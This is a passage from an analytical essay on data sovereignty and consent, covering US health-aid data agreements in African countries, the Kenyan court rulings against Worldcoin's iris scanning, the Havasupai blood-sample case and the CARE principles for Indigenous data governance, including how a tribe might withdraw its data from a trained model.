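Zambia delayed signing its health agreement with the United States for months. It questioned the data-sharing clauses, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but the United States also wanted access to its minerals. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *US: Global Health Aid Tied to Harmful Conditions*, cites a *New York Times* report that American officials had linked $1 billion in health aid to that access. A leaked State Department memo recommended showing a "willingness to publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale".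 Zambian civil society groups urged their government to refuse. Zambia signed on 8 October 2026, according to Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a table that now lists 36 countries. Only an unsigned draft of Zambia's agreement is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay won better terms.

Zimbabwe withdrew from its negotiations and does not appear in Public Citizen's table of signed agreements. A government spokesman, Nick Mangwana, said that aid should not create dependencies or "serve as a vehicle for strategic extraction". In September Health GAP, which campaigns for more spending on HIV treatment, warned that the standoff would lead to the collapse of Zimbabwe's health services. Any such collapse would harm patients rather than the ministers who refused, which raises the question of whether a state may make this choice for its communities.

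Uganda accepted broader terms than Kenya. Its package was close in size to Kenya's, at $1.7 billion over five years, but it gave the United States direct access to nine health data systems for seven years, including the one for individual medical records, Lerner and Barry-Jester report. The Ugandan lawyer Frank Ssekamwa told them that his country could accept exploitation or let people die, and called this "the essence of digital colonialism". The phrase fits the older colonialism better than Birhane's corporate kind, because here one government was dictating to another. Still, Kenya's narrower terms suggest that a government with strong data laws and a vocal opposition had some room to bargain.

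### Depending on a supplier abroad

Penda could leave OpenAI without much trouble. AI Consult uses a general model with written instructions, and Korom and colleagues say any other model could take its place. In the trial, the model cost 4 US cents per patient. At that price, Penda's 400,000 visits a year would cost about $16,000, so even a steep increase might be affordable. Replacing the proprietary record system from EasyClinic would probably be much harder.

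Kwet's objection to cloud software applies here, because OpenAI can change or withdraw the model and Penda cannot inspect it. Each new model also makes the existing evidence less useful, since both studies tested GPT-4o. Newer models are considerably better, but somebody in Kenya still has to test whether they give better advice in Penda's clinics.

Clinicians may also come to depend on the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on automated reasoning could erode their skills. In the 2025 study, however, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they were learning to avoid mistakes. They may also have been learning to write notes that the tool wouldn't flag. Having them work without the tool for a few weeks would show which explanation is right.

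Kenya's government has no comparable way out. No other donor is offering to replace the $1.6 billion, and interrupting HIV treatment can harm patients long before a ministry finds the money. Opponents of the agreement told the Court of Appeal that Kenya had already increased its own health spending to cover shortfalls. According to allAfrica's *Cabinet Okays Kenya-Us Health Deal to Strengthen Disease Surveillance* (2026), the agreement is also supposed to move more than 13,000 American-supported health workers into the public workforce. This is meant to reduce dependence in one respect, but Kenya will then have to pay the workers itself.

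In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon 1000, a plan to provide $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. It aims to reach 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Both organisations had paid for the studies at Penda. Those studies only modestly support the plan because the trial found no clear benefit to patients, although Agweyu and colleagues think clinics with lower standards than Penda's might gain more.

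Clinics in such a programme may find it harder to do what Penda did. Penda spent years building its records and testing earlier tools, and it chose a model before the company that made it offered help. When the maker is also a funder, a clinic has an incentive to accept that company's model without comparing it with others. Before its clinics come to rely on the tool, a health ministry that joins could protect itself by securing the right to switch models and settling who pays once the grant ends.

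## Worldcoin's iris scans in Kenya

The Kenyans who enrolled in Worldcoin in the summer of 2023 knew that a machine was scanning their eyes, whereas patients in Penda's first study may not have known that an AI model was reading their notes. Many of the Kenyans queued for the scan because the project gave them about $50 in cryptocurrency. The High Court later ruled that their consent was invalid. It had good grounds, but some of its reasons are much better than others, and the ruling also blocked a payment that many people wanted.

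### What the Orb is for

Worldcoin, now called World, offers a way to prove online that a user is a human and not an AI, and that the same human has not already enrolled. It belongs to Tools for Humanity, which has offices in San Francisco and Berlin. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was one of its founders, and Mureithi (2024), in *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities*, lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its backers. (This is the firm of Marc Andreessen, who tweeted about Indian anti-colonialism.)

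To enrol, a person looks into the Orb, a ball-shaped device with cameras inside. Software turns the iris pattern into a string of digits, called an iris code, and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If nothing matches, the person receives a World ID on their phone. When a website later requires proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the holder has a valid ID without revealing whose it is.

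The company also gives people who enrol its own cryptocurrency, and says the network might one day distribute a universal basic income. The need for such a system has grown as AI has improved. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the company now offers its checks to banks as a defence against fraud.

The design protects privacy in one respect, since a website need not learn the user's name, but users have to trust the company about the rest. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) pointed out that the Orb's hardware was not fully open to inspection, and that the original team and its foundation still controlled the project, which they described as decentralised.

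### From field test to suspension

Scanning in Kenya began in May 2021, two years before the public launch, as part of a field test in some two dozen countries. BuzzFeed News reported that the company had stored almost half a million iris scans worldwide by spring 2022. It concluded from internal documents that the test was mainly useful for developing the Orb. Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner learned of the scans only in 2022, when BuzzFeed contacted the office for its story.

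The regulator then acted inconsistently. In June 2022 it told the company to restrict its processing of Kenyans' data for 60 days or until it gave a clear legal basis, whichever came later. On 14 September the company's lawyers wrote that it would carry on regardless. The next day the regulator registered the company's German arm as a data controller, an organisation that decides how to use personal data. In *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (High Court of Kenya, 2024), Justice Kanyi Kimondo blamed the regulator's "laxity" and described its later enforcement as an attempt to cover up negligence.

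Worldcoin launched publicly in late July 2023, and its agents signed people up in shopping malls and other public places. Each person who enrolled received 25 tokens, worth about 7,000 shillings. Quartz reported that many people moved the tokens to the exchange Binance and withdrew the money through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile payment service. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the payment of about $50 with an income of $2.15 a day. At that income, $50 takes more than three weeks to earn. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, an analysis from Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that over 350,000 Kenyans had enrolled within a week of the launch, though some may have enrolled during the field test.

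The government suspended the project on 2 August. Later that month the High Court ordered the company to stop processing new biometric data until the regulator's case was heard, as JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported. In September the regulator cancelled the company's registration.

Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, whose witnesses included the head of Sense Marketing, one of about 20 firms that worked for Worldcoin in Kenya. Parliament of Kenya's *Ad Hoc Committee of Inquiry into the Worldcoin* records his admission that nobody had signed anything and that his agents might have scanned children. The committee concluded that Tools for Humanity had broken laws on data protection, consumer protection and cybercrime, and wanted the regulators to block its websites. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin a threat to Kenya’s statehood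 say lawmakers* also reports talk of espionage. That accusation seems to have had no result, and The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data* reports that the director of public prosecutions later closed the inquiry with no police action.

Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska (2026) argue in *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty* that the company deliberately worked in legal grey areas, complying with data protection rules as little as it could while using cryptocurrency to grow fast. The correspondence with the regulator fits that description, although the regulator itself created the grey area by registering the company one day after the company announced its defiance.

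### The judgment of May 2025

Five organisations, led by the constitutional rights group Katiba Institute, sued in August 2023. Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya decided the case, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, on 5 May 2025. She found that the companies had started collecting iris and face scans before registering, had sent the data abroad without showing that Kenyan law allowed it, and had used the Orb without the approval that communications equipment needs. Her two most important findings were that the companies had no adequate impact assessment, a study of the risks to people that the law requires before risky processing starts, and that the consent was "neither free, specific, nor informed".

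The company answered that participation was voluntary and informed, and that it had exchanged no ordinary currency for anyone's data. The second point is weak, because enrolees could convert the tokens into shillings on their phones. The company also said it had submitted an impact assessment in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023. It did, but the first version came a year after the scanning began and left the regulator unsure of the project's legal basis, and the update came after the suspension. Aburili wrote at one point that the companies had failed to conduct an assessment, but her orders also cover the use of an inadequate one, and that description fits the record better.

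Alex Blania, the chief executive, had offered MPs a different defence. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin boom hits a wall in Kenya, despite CEO’s pleas* quotes his argument that Kenya's planned state identity cards would store more biometric data than the Orb did. That may well be right, but in 2021 Kenya's High Court had faulted the government too, for issuing its Huduma identity cards without an impact assessment.

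For this reason the ruling, like India's on Free Basics, does not depend on the idea of colonialism. Nora Mbagathi, the Katiba Institute's director, did make that charge in a statement welcoming the outcome, saying that Africans in particular "are considered an extractable data source". Her claim is close to what Couldry and Mejias mean by data colonialism. The field test is better evidence for it than most of their examples, because the company used people's eyes to improve a product.

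Aburili quashed the decision to collect the data. She prohibited further collection without an adequate impact assessment, or with consent "obtained through inducement of a cryptocurrency". She also gave the companies seven days to destroy the biometric data they had collected in Kenya, under the regulator's supervision.

The regulator confirmed the deletion more than eight months later, in a notice that Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) dates to 20 January 2026. *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026) quotes the regulator as saying that the company had deleted "all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens". Outsiders have to trust the regulator on this, and its earlier record in the case was poor. The order also covered only the data, not any model the company had already trained on them,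 which would retain what it had learned from the iris photographs after they were deleted.

### When a payment undermines consent

The clearest way to make consent unfree is to threaten someone, so that she is worse off if she refuses. Nobody threatened the Kenyans who queued for the iris scans, and anyone who walked away still had everything she came with.

Aburili reasoned that consent was not free because people might feel they had to agree in order to get the reward. Taken literally, this would mean that people who agree to clean offices for pay don't consent freely either. Her stronger point was that the tokens could be irresistible to people who did not know their rights. On this view, whether consent is free depends on how the money affects a person's judgement. Suppose one woman knows that the company may train AI on her iris image, doesn't mind, and wants the $50. Another would object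 if she thought about it, but the $50 and the moving queue keep her from asking. Both receive the same sum, but only the first consents freely.

A regulator cannot know why each person in a queue agreed to a scan, so it has to look at how the company made the offer. Medical researchers often pay volunteers, and few people call that improper, largely because an ethics committee has first checked that the risks are reasonable. The payment then cannot tempt anyone into taking an unreasonable risk. An impact assessment could provide a similar check on paid iris scans. The missing assessment mattered because it left the risk to be judged only by people who needed the money.

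Other features of the offer also matter:

- Whoever explains the scan should not profit from a yes. Worldcoin paid its Orb operators for each person they enrolled.
- People should be able to refuse one use of their data and still be paid for another. Worldcoin's form asked for a single consent to everything.
- People should be able to change their minds and keep the money. The organisations that sued said that anyone who withdrew would lose the tokens. One of Worldcoin's Kenyan contractors replied that users could withdraw and have their data deleted, which does not quite answer the point.

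By these standards the $50 was an inducement. The amount alone would not have made it one.

Some people think paying only $50 for a permanent identifier was exploitative. Paying $500 would be fairer, but it would also make the offer harder to resist. No price can resolve both concerns, so a regulator who shares them has to reduce the risk or improve the explanation people receive.

At least two regulators outside Kenya have also objected to the payment. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred the company from paying for iris scans, but did not ban unpaid scans. It reasoned that payment could interfere with people's free choice, especially if they were in need. That autumn the Philippine privacy commission ordered the company to stop processing data, partly because it thought payment had compromised consent.

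### What an enrolee would have had to know

Aburili said that before agreeing, a person must understand what data the company collects and why, how it will use and share the data, what the risks are, and that they can withdraw consent. A person can understand all this without knowing cryptography, but in Worldcoin's case the accurate answers were fairly complicated.

The company told the regulator in September 2023 that the iris codes were in the United States and that images of faces and irises were in Italy or South Africa, depending on which connection was faster at sign-up. The Worldcoin Foundation, which was not registered in Kenya, held both. But Sense Marketing, whose agents were supposed to educate the public, believed that the Orb stored nothing and that all scans were deleted after the check. This was not true in general, though it may have been nearly true of some enrolees' images,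 since the regulator's documents refer to people "opting into data custody", which suggests that keeping the images was optional. An agent who believed that all scans were deleted could not have explained that choice properly.

An enrolee would also have needed to know what the transfer of her data meant for her. The organisations that sued said the company's privacy policy required disputes to be arbitrated outside Kenya. If so, an enrolee whose sign-up was worth $50 would have had to take a complaint about her data to arbitration abroad, against a foundation in the Cayman Islands.

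The regulator told the court that the consent form covered training AI models on images of irises, as well as comparing iris codes, improving algorithms, detecting human users and training staff. It also covered sending the data to Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Britain. A person could reasonably accept the comparison of iris codes, which a World ID requires, and refuse the rest, but the form did not give her that choice. Investigators also found that some staff accepted the terms on people's behalf.

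Withdrawal of consent is the hardest to explain, because the system has to keep some trace of a person's iris even after she withdraws. Otherwise she could enroll again for a second ID and more tokens. If that trace is stolen, she can't replace her iris as she could a password.

Hardly anyone in London or San Francisco reads terms and conditions either, but most of those terms do not concern a permanent feature of the body. A page of plain Swahili read aloud would have covered most of what mattered. The company promised never to sell biometric data, and Kimondo said he had no cause to doubt it. He still doubted that all the enrolees had given full or informed consent, and they would not have learned about the training from a promise about selling.

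### Whether the ruling was paternalistic

Aburili wrote that the company was "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". The obvious objection is that these were adults who had found a quick way to earn several weeks' income, and a judge who will never need $50 took it away. A poor person has few things that a rich company wants to buy, and forbidding her to sell one of them because she is poor leaves her still poor, with one fewer option. The five organisations did not need an enrolee's permission to sue, and Aburili quotes no enrolees in her judgment.

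The objection is strong against the part of the ruling on payment, because the judge's order, read strictly, would bar the company from giving tokens even to a well-informed engineer who wanted both the ID and the money. It is much weaker against the rest. A woman who was never told about the AI training did not decide to accept it, so the court did not override a decision of hers. Requiring an impact assessment and an honest explanation still leaves her free to sell her data afterwards. A sale can also affect people who never enrolled, because data about some people can be used to draw conclusions about others.

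The queues show that people wanted $50, but not that they would have accepted the scan if they had understood it. The company could have tested this by paying people to listen to an explanation, whether or not they then agreed to the scan. It would have needed some way to stop people from collecting the money twice, which is the problem the Orb was built to solve. A court would have found it much harder to say that people were lured if they had already been paid when they agreed.

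## From the Havasupai blood samples to the CARE Principles

A person who sells an iris scan mostly risks her own data. But when members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood to Arizona State University (ASU) in the early 1990s, researchers used it to draw conclusions about the whole tribe, including people who had given none. The dispute that followed became a standard example of a harm that individual consent cannot prevent. Indigenous organisations in several countries have developed rules for data about a whole people, the best known of which are the CARE Principles of 2019.

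### What happened to the blood

The Havasupai live in Supai Village, at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an ASU anthropologist who had worked there since 1963, to look into diabetes, which affected nearly half the tribe. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow. She also wanted to study schizophrenia, and he told her the tribe would probably not be interested, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). Almost immediately, she applied for a grant to study schizophrenia and received it.

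Researchers took blood from more than 200 people, and in return ASU let 15 tribe members attend some summer courses for free. In November 1991 Markow reported that there was too little genetic variation among members to link diabetes to their genes. That largely settled the original question, but researchers at ASU and elsewhere went on using the blood. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) cites a count of 23 papers and dissertations, 15 of which dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration instead of diabetes. The migration studies concerned people moving from Asia to North America, whereas the Havasupai believe they originated in the Grand Canyon.

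The two sides disagree about what the donors agreed to. More than 100 of them signed a form that gave the purpose as studying "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", and Markow argued that this covered any disease. But the staff who drew the blood told people that the project was about diabetes. A new collector said that from 1991 he asked only for spoken consent, so those donors would never have seen the wording. Markow says he did collect forms and that they must have been lost. Her reading of the form could cover research on schizophrenia, but hardly research on migration, which is not a disorder.

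In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe who was studying at ASU, went to a doctoral student's dissertation defence and asked whether he had permission to use the blood. He had assumed Markow had obtained it. In May the tribe banished ASU's staff from the reservation. A lawyer accepted by both sides then investigated for the university's governing board, and most of the details above come from his report.

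The tribe and 52 of its members sued in 2004. A federal court dismissed the informed consent claim, reasoning that the donors had understood and agreed to the blood draw, so their consent was valid even if researchers had lied about the purpose. It also dismissed the claims the tribe brought on its members' behalf. Some claims survived, including negligence. After a long dispute over whether the tribe's letters of complaint had been detailed enough, the Arizona Court of Appeals revived the case in 2008.

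The case was settled without a trial, so it set no legal precedent. Mello and Wolf (2010) report in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that ASU agreed in April 2010 to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, about $17,000 each. ASU also had to return the remaining samples and name the institutions to which it had sent others. By then 32 of the donors had died. Markow denied wrongdoing and said she had been doing good science.

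### A harm that no signature covers

Group harm is harm to people as members of a group, including members who never took part. Markow's 1991 grant application shows how it can arise. It put the rate of schizophrenia among the Havasupai at 7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent elsewhere, and traced every case to one man, a shaman who lived in the 1880s. A pharmacist who oversaw medical services in the village did not know where the figure came from, because he knew of no study that had measured it. If an employer believed the figure, it would count against any Havasupai applicant, whether or not she had given blood.

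Refusing to take part would not have protected her, because a single donor has almost no influence over what researchers conclude about her tribe. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers test 200 randomly chosen members and find that 14, or 7 per cent, have some condition. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, and it is still about 3.5 if one donor withdraws. If half the donors withdraw, it widens to about 5, and the researchers can still report a rate well above 1 per cent.

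Removing donors' names doesn't protect the tribe, because a paper about the Havasupai still identifies them as a group. American research rules nevertheless treated identification of individuals as the main danger. Drabiak-Syed explains that under the official guidance, a laboratory that received coded samples and could not readily identify the donors was not doing research on human subjects. No ethics committee therefore had to consider whether the laboratory's work might harm the tribe. Experts seem to have become somewhat more concerned about harm to groups since then. Beskow, Hammack and Brelsford (2018) interviewed 60 experts, mostly American, for *Thought leader perspectives on benefits and harms in precision medicine research*. Harm to identifiable groups was a prominent theme in the interviews, more so than in the usual consent forms.

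Stigma is the easiest harm to establish in this case. The donors' lawyers said that many of their clients had become afraid to visit the clinic, which is dangerous in a village with so much diabetes. A 2010 opinion piece, *Havasupai blood case marks a loss for science*, mentions a fear that the findings could undermine the tribe's claim to its land.

The harm from the migration studies is harder to define. Most archaeologists already thought that the ancestors of Native Americans came from Asia, and the tribe had no right to stop them from saying so. A more convincing argument is that the researchers wronged the donors by using blood they gave for the sake of their health as evidence against their religion. That would be wrong even if the finding was true and nobody's beliefs changed.

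If all 200 donors had signed an honest form about schizophrenia, the rest of the tribe would still have borne the stigma without having had a say. Someone with authority to speak for the tribe would have had to weigh that risk. The tribal council had in fact heard about the project, but Martin had repeatedly assured it that diabetes was the only purpose. (Researchers can also bypass a council by recruiting members who live in cities, as *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* points out.)

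### From OCAP to Indigenous data sovereignty

First Nations, the largest group of Indigenous Peoples in Canada, had drawn a similar conclusion before the Havasupai learned how their blood samples had been used. In 1998, the steering committee of a national health survey of First Nations and Inuit settled on the principles of ownership, control and access, and soon added possession to form the acronym OCAP. The First Nations Information Governance Centre has looked after the principles since 2010 and describes them as a response to research that had not respected First Nations' rights (FNIGC, 2022).

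Under OCAP, a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns her personal information. It controls how researchers collect and use that information, and it can see it no matter who holds it. Possession means physically holding the data, and it may be the most useful of the four principles in practice, because an institution that holds the only copy can ignore the owner. If the Havasupai had kept their samples in their own freezer, the doctoral student would have had to ask the tribe for them. The *OCAP Brochure 2019* (2019) says OCAP is "not a doctrine or a prescription", since each community decides for itself who may collect data and why.

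Networks with similar aims formed in other countries, including Te Mana Raraunga among the Māori, Maiam nayri Wingara in Australia, and the US Indigenous Data Sovereignty Network. A 2015 workshop in Canberra and a book the next year helped establish a shared name for their position, Indigenous data sovereignty, which is the right of Indigenous Peoples to govern data that come from them or are about them. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) bases this right on the right of self-determination and on the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

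The word "sovereignty" is close to literal for a recognised tribe in the United States, which has its own government and can pass laws about research on its land. It is more of an aspiration for a people whose state recognises no such government. Carroll and colleagues extend the doctrine well beyond blood, to data about land and wildlife, census and health records, and oral histories, whoever collected them.

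### How CARE answers FAIR

While these networks were forming, mainstream science was moving towards sharing more data. Under the FAIR principles, published in 2016, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A FAIR dataset has a permanent identifier, a searchable description and a standard way to request it, which may involve a password. It uses common formats so software can combine it with other data, and it comes with a clear licence and a record of its origin.

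FAIR does not require anyone to make data public, but it also does not address whether the people described would welcome another use. A searchable catalogue of the Havasupai samples could have helped more laboratories find them. A licence limiting the samples to diabetes research would have helped, but FAIR leaves its terms to whoever holds the data, in this case ASU.

On 8 November 2018 Indigenous researchers and their allies met in Gaborone, Botswana, to draft their own principles. They compared existing frameworks and concluded that the mainstream ones dealt well with data, but that the Indigenous ones also dealt with people and purposes, so they decided to supplement FAIR rather than replace it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the result as the *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019), which has four principles with three sub-principles each.

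Collective benefit means that governments and institutions should help Indigenous communities use data for their own development (C1). Data should help communities plan services and see what governments are doing (C2), and communities should receive a fair share of any value others create from their data (C3).

The first sub-principle of authority to control (A1) recognizes a people's rights in its data, including collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent, which a UN expert study on data also discusses. "Data for governance" (A2) means that an Indigenous government should be able to get the data it needs to govern, including data that others hold. "Governance of data" (A3) means that that government should set the rules for who else may use the data.

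Under the Responsibility principle, those who work with the data should build respectful relationships with the people concerned (R1). According to Imperial College London's *Introducing the CARE Principles*, they also take on a "reciprocal responsibility" to improve data skills in the community and support a local workforce and infrastructure (R2). R3 calls for resources to produce data grounded in Indigenous languages and worldviews.

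Ethics covers harm and benefit (E1), justice (E2) and future use (E3). Under E1, data should not stigmatise a people, and the people themselves should judge what counts as harm. Under E2, Indigenous people should be represented in decisions, to offset differences in power. Under E3, data holders should consider later uses and record any limits on them in the metadata. In the Havasupai case, E1 would have applied to the schizophrenia research, and E3 to almost everything that happened after 1991.

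An archive can satisfy both sets of principles. A tribe might publish a catalogue entry that describes its health records and how researchers can apply for access, while keeping the records closed. The conflict is with funders and governments that want data to be open by default. Carroll and colleagues found that the Open Data Charter, a set of principles for governments, directly addressed only one of the four CARE principles, collective benefit.

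### A tribal archive and a diagnostic model

Suppose a developer asks a tribal health department for 9,000 photographs of patients' eyes, with diagnoses, to train a model that detects diabetic eye disease. CARE contains no instructions for training a model, but the table gives one reasonable reading of what it would require in this case.

| Principle | Before training | During training | After training |
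|---|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Agree on what the tribe will receive, such as free use of the model in its clinic | Check that the model works on the tribe's own patients | Deliver the model and share any income |
| Authority to control | Get the tribe's permission for this one purpose, as well as patients' consent | Train on a computer that the tribe controls | Ask again before selling the model or adapting it to another disease |
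| Responsibility | Explain the project in plain terms, in the tribe's language where needed | Pay and train local staff to take part | Publish evidence of what the tribe gained |
| Ethics | Ask the tribe which harms it fears | Pause if one of them becomes likely | Let the tribe see results before publication, and record limits on reuse |

These duties can conflict. If the developer publishes the model's accuracy on the tribe's patients, other tribes can judge whether to use it, but the figures may also reveal how common the disease is in this tribe. Under E1 the tribe decides whether to allow publication, and it could reasonably decide either way.

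The difficulty is more serious if the tribe later changes its mind, because a developer can't take back what a model has learned from the photographs the way ASU could return the vials it still had. The model consists of millions of numbers. Thousands of times during training, software runs a batch of photographs through the model, compares its answers with the diagnoses, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. No single number stores a particular patient's photograph, so the developer can't find her contribution and delete it.

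There are three main ways around this, all imperfect:

- The developer can destroy the model and train a new one without the data. This is the most reliable method. It might take a day for a small model of this kind, but it would be enormously expensive for a large language model.
- The developer can plan for withdrawals by dividing the data into, say, ten parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. If the tribe's photographs are all in one part, the developer can discard that model and keep the other nine. The drawback is that each model learns from fewer photographs, so the combined system may be less accurate.
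- The developer can adjust the finished model to weaken the influence of the tribe's data. This is cheaper, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

None of these methods affects copies that customers have already downloaded, or a second model trained on the first one's answers. The tribe therefore has most of its bargaining power before training starts. It could insist that the model stay on a server instead of being given to customers to download, that permission expire after five years, and that the developer pay for retraining if the tribe withdraws.

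Medical research already limits withdrawal. Beskow and colleagues interviewed experts about a hypothetical study of a million Americans, in which participants could stop future uses of their data but could not withdraw it from past or ongoing studies. This limit is sensible for a published paper, which is finished and which other people may have relied on. But a model keeps making new predictions, so running it after the tribe has withdrawn is more like continuing the research than keeping a published paper available.

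That is a good reason to let the tribe stop the model, though not necessarily immediately. A clinic across the country may be using it to decide which patients need urgent treatment, and some of them could lose their sight if it were withdrawn. A notice period long enough to train a replacement would respect the tribe's decision without harming those patients.

### Labels and provenance records

Principles are of little use to a researcher who cannot tell where a file came from. Local Contexts, an organisation whose work Carroll and colleagues hope to extend, supplies two kinds of marker to help with this. Communities write and apply labels, which might state that a recording is for non-commercial use, that people should hear it only in a certain season, or that the community has verified consent for a set of samples. Museums and researchers apply notices, which state that Indigenous people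 have an interest in an item even though nobody has yet worked out the terms.

Labels inform people but are not licences, so a company that ignores one has not necessarily broken any law. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, uses its own Kaitiakitanga licence. Labels also get lost easily. If a developer's software saves only a photograph and a diagnosis, it drops the label, and the next developer never sees it.

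In 2025, the engineering body IEEE issued standard 2890, *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data*. Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has handled them. A common standard matters because this record is only useful if the next institution's software can read it. The standard is a recommendation, so nobody has to follow it unless a contract or law requires it.

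Better provenance records might well have changed what happened at ASU. The doctoral student assumed that his senior colleague had arranged permission, and no one has shown that he defied a restriction. A note on each sample reading "diabetes research only, ask the tribal council about anything else" would have made that assumption hard to maintain. It would have done much less to stop a researcher who believed that the consent form allowed her work.

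### Who has adopted CARE

In their 2020 paper, Carroll and colleagues named three early adopters of the CARE Principles, but the evidence of adoption was thin. The Research Data Alliance had hosted the group that wrote the principles, so its support was to be expected. The Smithsonian Institution had issued a directive on sensitive material, which Carroll and colleagues described as an opportunity to bring CARE in later. The Open Data Charter had held a conversation about CARE.

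CARE has since spread widely through official guidance. The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* and *CARE Principles*, from Australia's national research data body, ARDC, both recommend it to researchers. The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* suggests that it is relevant to any research on people, especially marginalised groups. This extension is reasonable, since a poor non-Indigenous village can also suffer group harm. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty in Genomics and Human Genetics* (Halmai, Taitingfong and colleagues, 2025) advises geneticists on how to build the doctrine into their studies.

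However, guidance is weak evidence of what researchers do in practice. Imperial College London's *Understanding the CARE Principles* (2026) says that CARE remains less well known than FAIR. It suggests that trust takes time to build, while research grants are short and young researchers are under pressure to publish. A librarian can also carry out much of FAIR alone, whereas CARE requires another party's agreement.

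Some of the more convincing work is happening within Indigenous organisations. Baysa, Lopez and Fred wrote in *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* (November 2026) that nearly all the data their organisation, the Tucson Indian Center in Arizona, used to collect was meant to answer other people's questions. The centre is now changing how it governs data. In New Zealand, Hill reported in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (2026) that the technologist Amber Craig and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, were considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it at the marae.

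### Objections and replies

CARE has no regulator, court or penalty, so a developer who took the tribe's photographs and broke every principle would face no consequences under CARE itself. But binding rules did not help the Havasupai donors much either. Federal regulations already required researchers to explain the purposes of a study, and the court held that the donors could not sue under them. Principles can also become binding when someone writes them into a contract, a funder's conditions or a law. *Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms in East Asia* describes how Taiwan requires Indigenous groups' collective consent both for research on them and for publishing the results, although officials were still debating the detailed rules when the paper appeared. A tribe with its own government can refuse entry to researchers, as the Havasupai did, but by then others had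 been storing the blood for a decade.

A second complaint is that the duties are vague. R3 requires resources for data in Indigenous languages without specifying who should pay or how much. A developer could hold one workshop and claim to have built capacity. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to create the tools and policies to carry out the principles. They could fairly add that more exact rules would impose one procedure on thousands of different peoples, which is roughly what the principles were meant to prevent. A developer and a tribe can specify the duties in a contract, but this works better for tribes that can afford a lawyer.

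The breadth of the claim is a bigger problem. Carroll and colleagues' definition of Indigenous data includes data about everyone in an Indigenous community, even non-Indigenous residents, and data that governments and other outsiders collected. Taken literally, it would include a visiting teacher's health record. Suppose a university uses public records and satellite images to show that wells on a reservation are contaminated, and the tribal council, which manages the wells, would prefer to keep this secret. If the council could block the study, the people drinking the water would suffer.

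One reply is that data can be collected lawfully and still be used unfairly. The federal court treated the Havasupai's consent to having their blood drawn as enough, yet most people would still say that something went wrong. This reply is strong for blood, health records and sacred songs, which people share in confidence or for a purpose, but weak for the contaminated wells. The claim to control should probably be strongest where people entrusted the data to someone, and weakest where anyone could have gathered the facts by looking. The other demand in CARE, that outsiders give Indigenous governments access to the data they hold, is easier to accept in all these cases, since the council needs to know about the wells even if its claim to control the data is weak.

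Scientists have worried most about the burden on research. After the settlement, David Usborne reported that David Karp, a medical researcher in Texas, wondered whether scientists would have to create "some massive database of people's wishes for their DNA specimens". Such a database may have sounded absurd in 2010 but is now fairly ordinary software, and Local Contexts labels are a simple version of it. The time needed to negotiate with a community is a more lasting burden.

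Nanibaa' Garrison interviewed people about how the Havasupai case had affected genetic research. Most saw no direct effect on their own work. Those who did spoke of protecting themselves with broader consent forms, or of avoiding Indigenous communities altogether. Broader forms would make the original problem worse, because they ask each donor to agree in advance to uses that nobody has described to the tribe.

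The Navajo Nation has had a moratorium on genetic research since 2002, and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024) warns that the Nation's members risk missing the benefits of personalised medicine. The moratorium predates the Havasupai lawsuit and CARE, so neither caused it, but it suggests that distrust can prevent more research than any set of rules. *Extending the CARE Principles from tribal research policies to benefit sharing* cites both the Havasupai and the Nuu-chah-nulth, a people in western Canada whose blood University of British Columbia researchers collected, to explain why Indigenous communities hesitate to take part in research. If CARE made them more willing, it could increase research, but that has yet to be demonstrated.

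Finally, an institution may put CARE on its website without changing its practices. As a partial remedy, the Responsibility principle says data users should provide "meaningful and openly available evidence" of how Indigenous Peoples have benefited. In Canada, FNIGC (2020) offered to certify research projects that met OCAP's standards, which at least left the judgement to First Nations. An outsider could also ask an institution to name a project it altered or abandoned because an Indigenous community objected. An institution that has followed CARE for years and handled many requests should be able to name at least one.

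## Free, prior and informed consent in law, and its extension to AI

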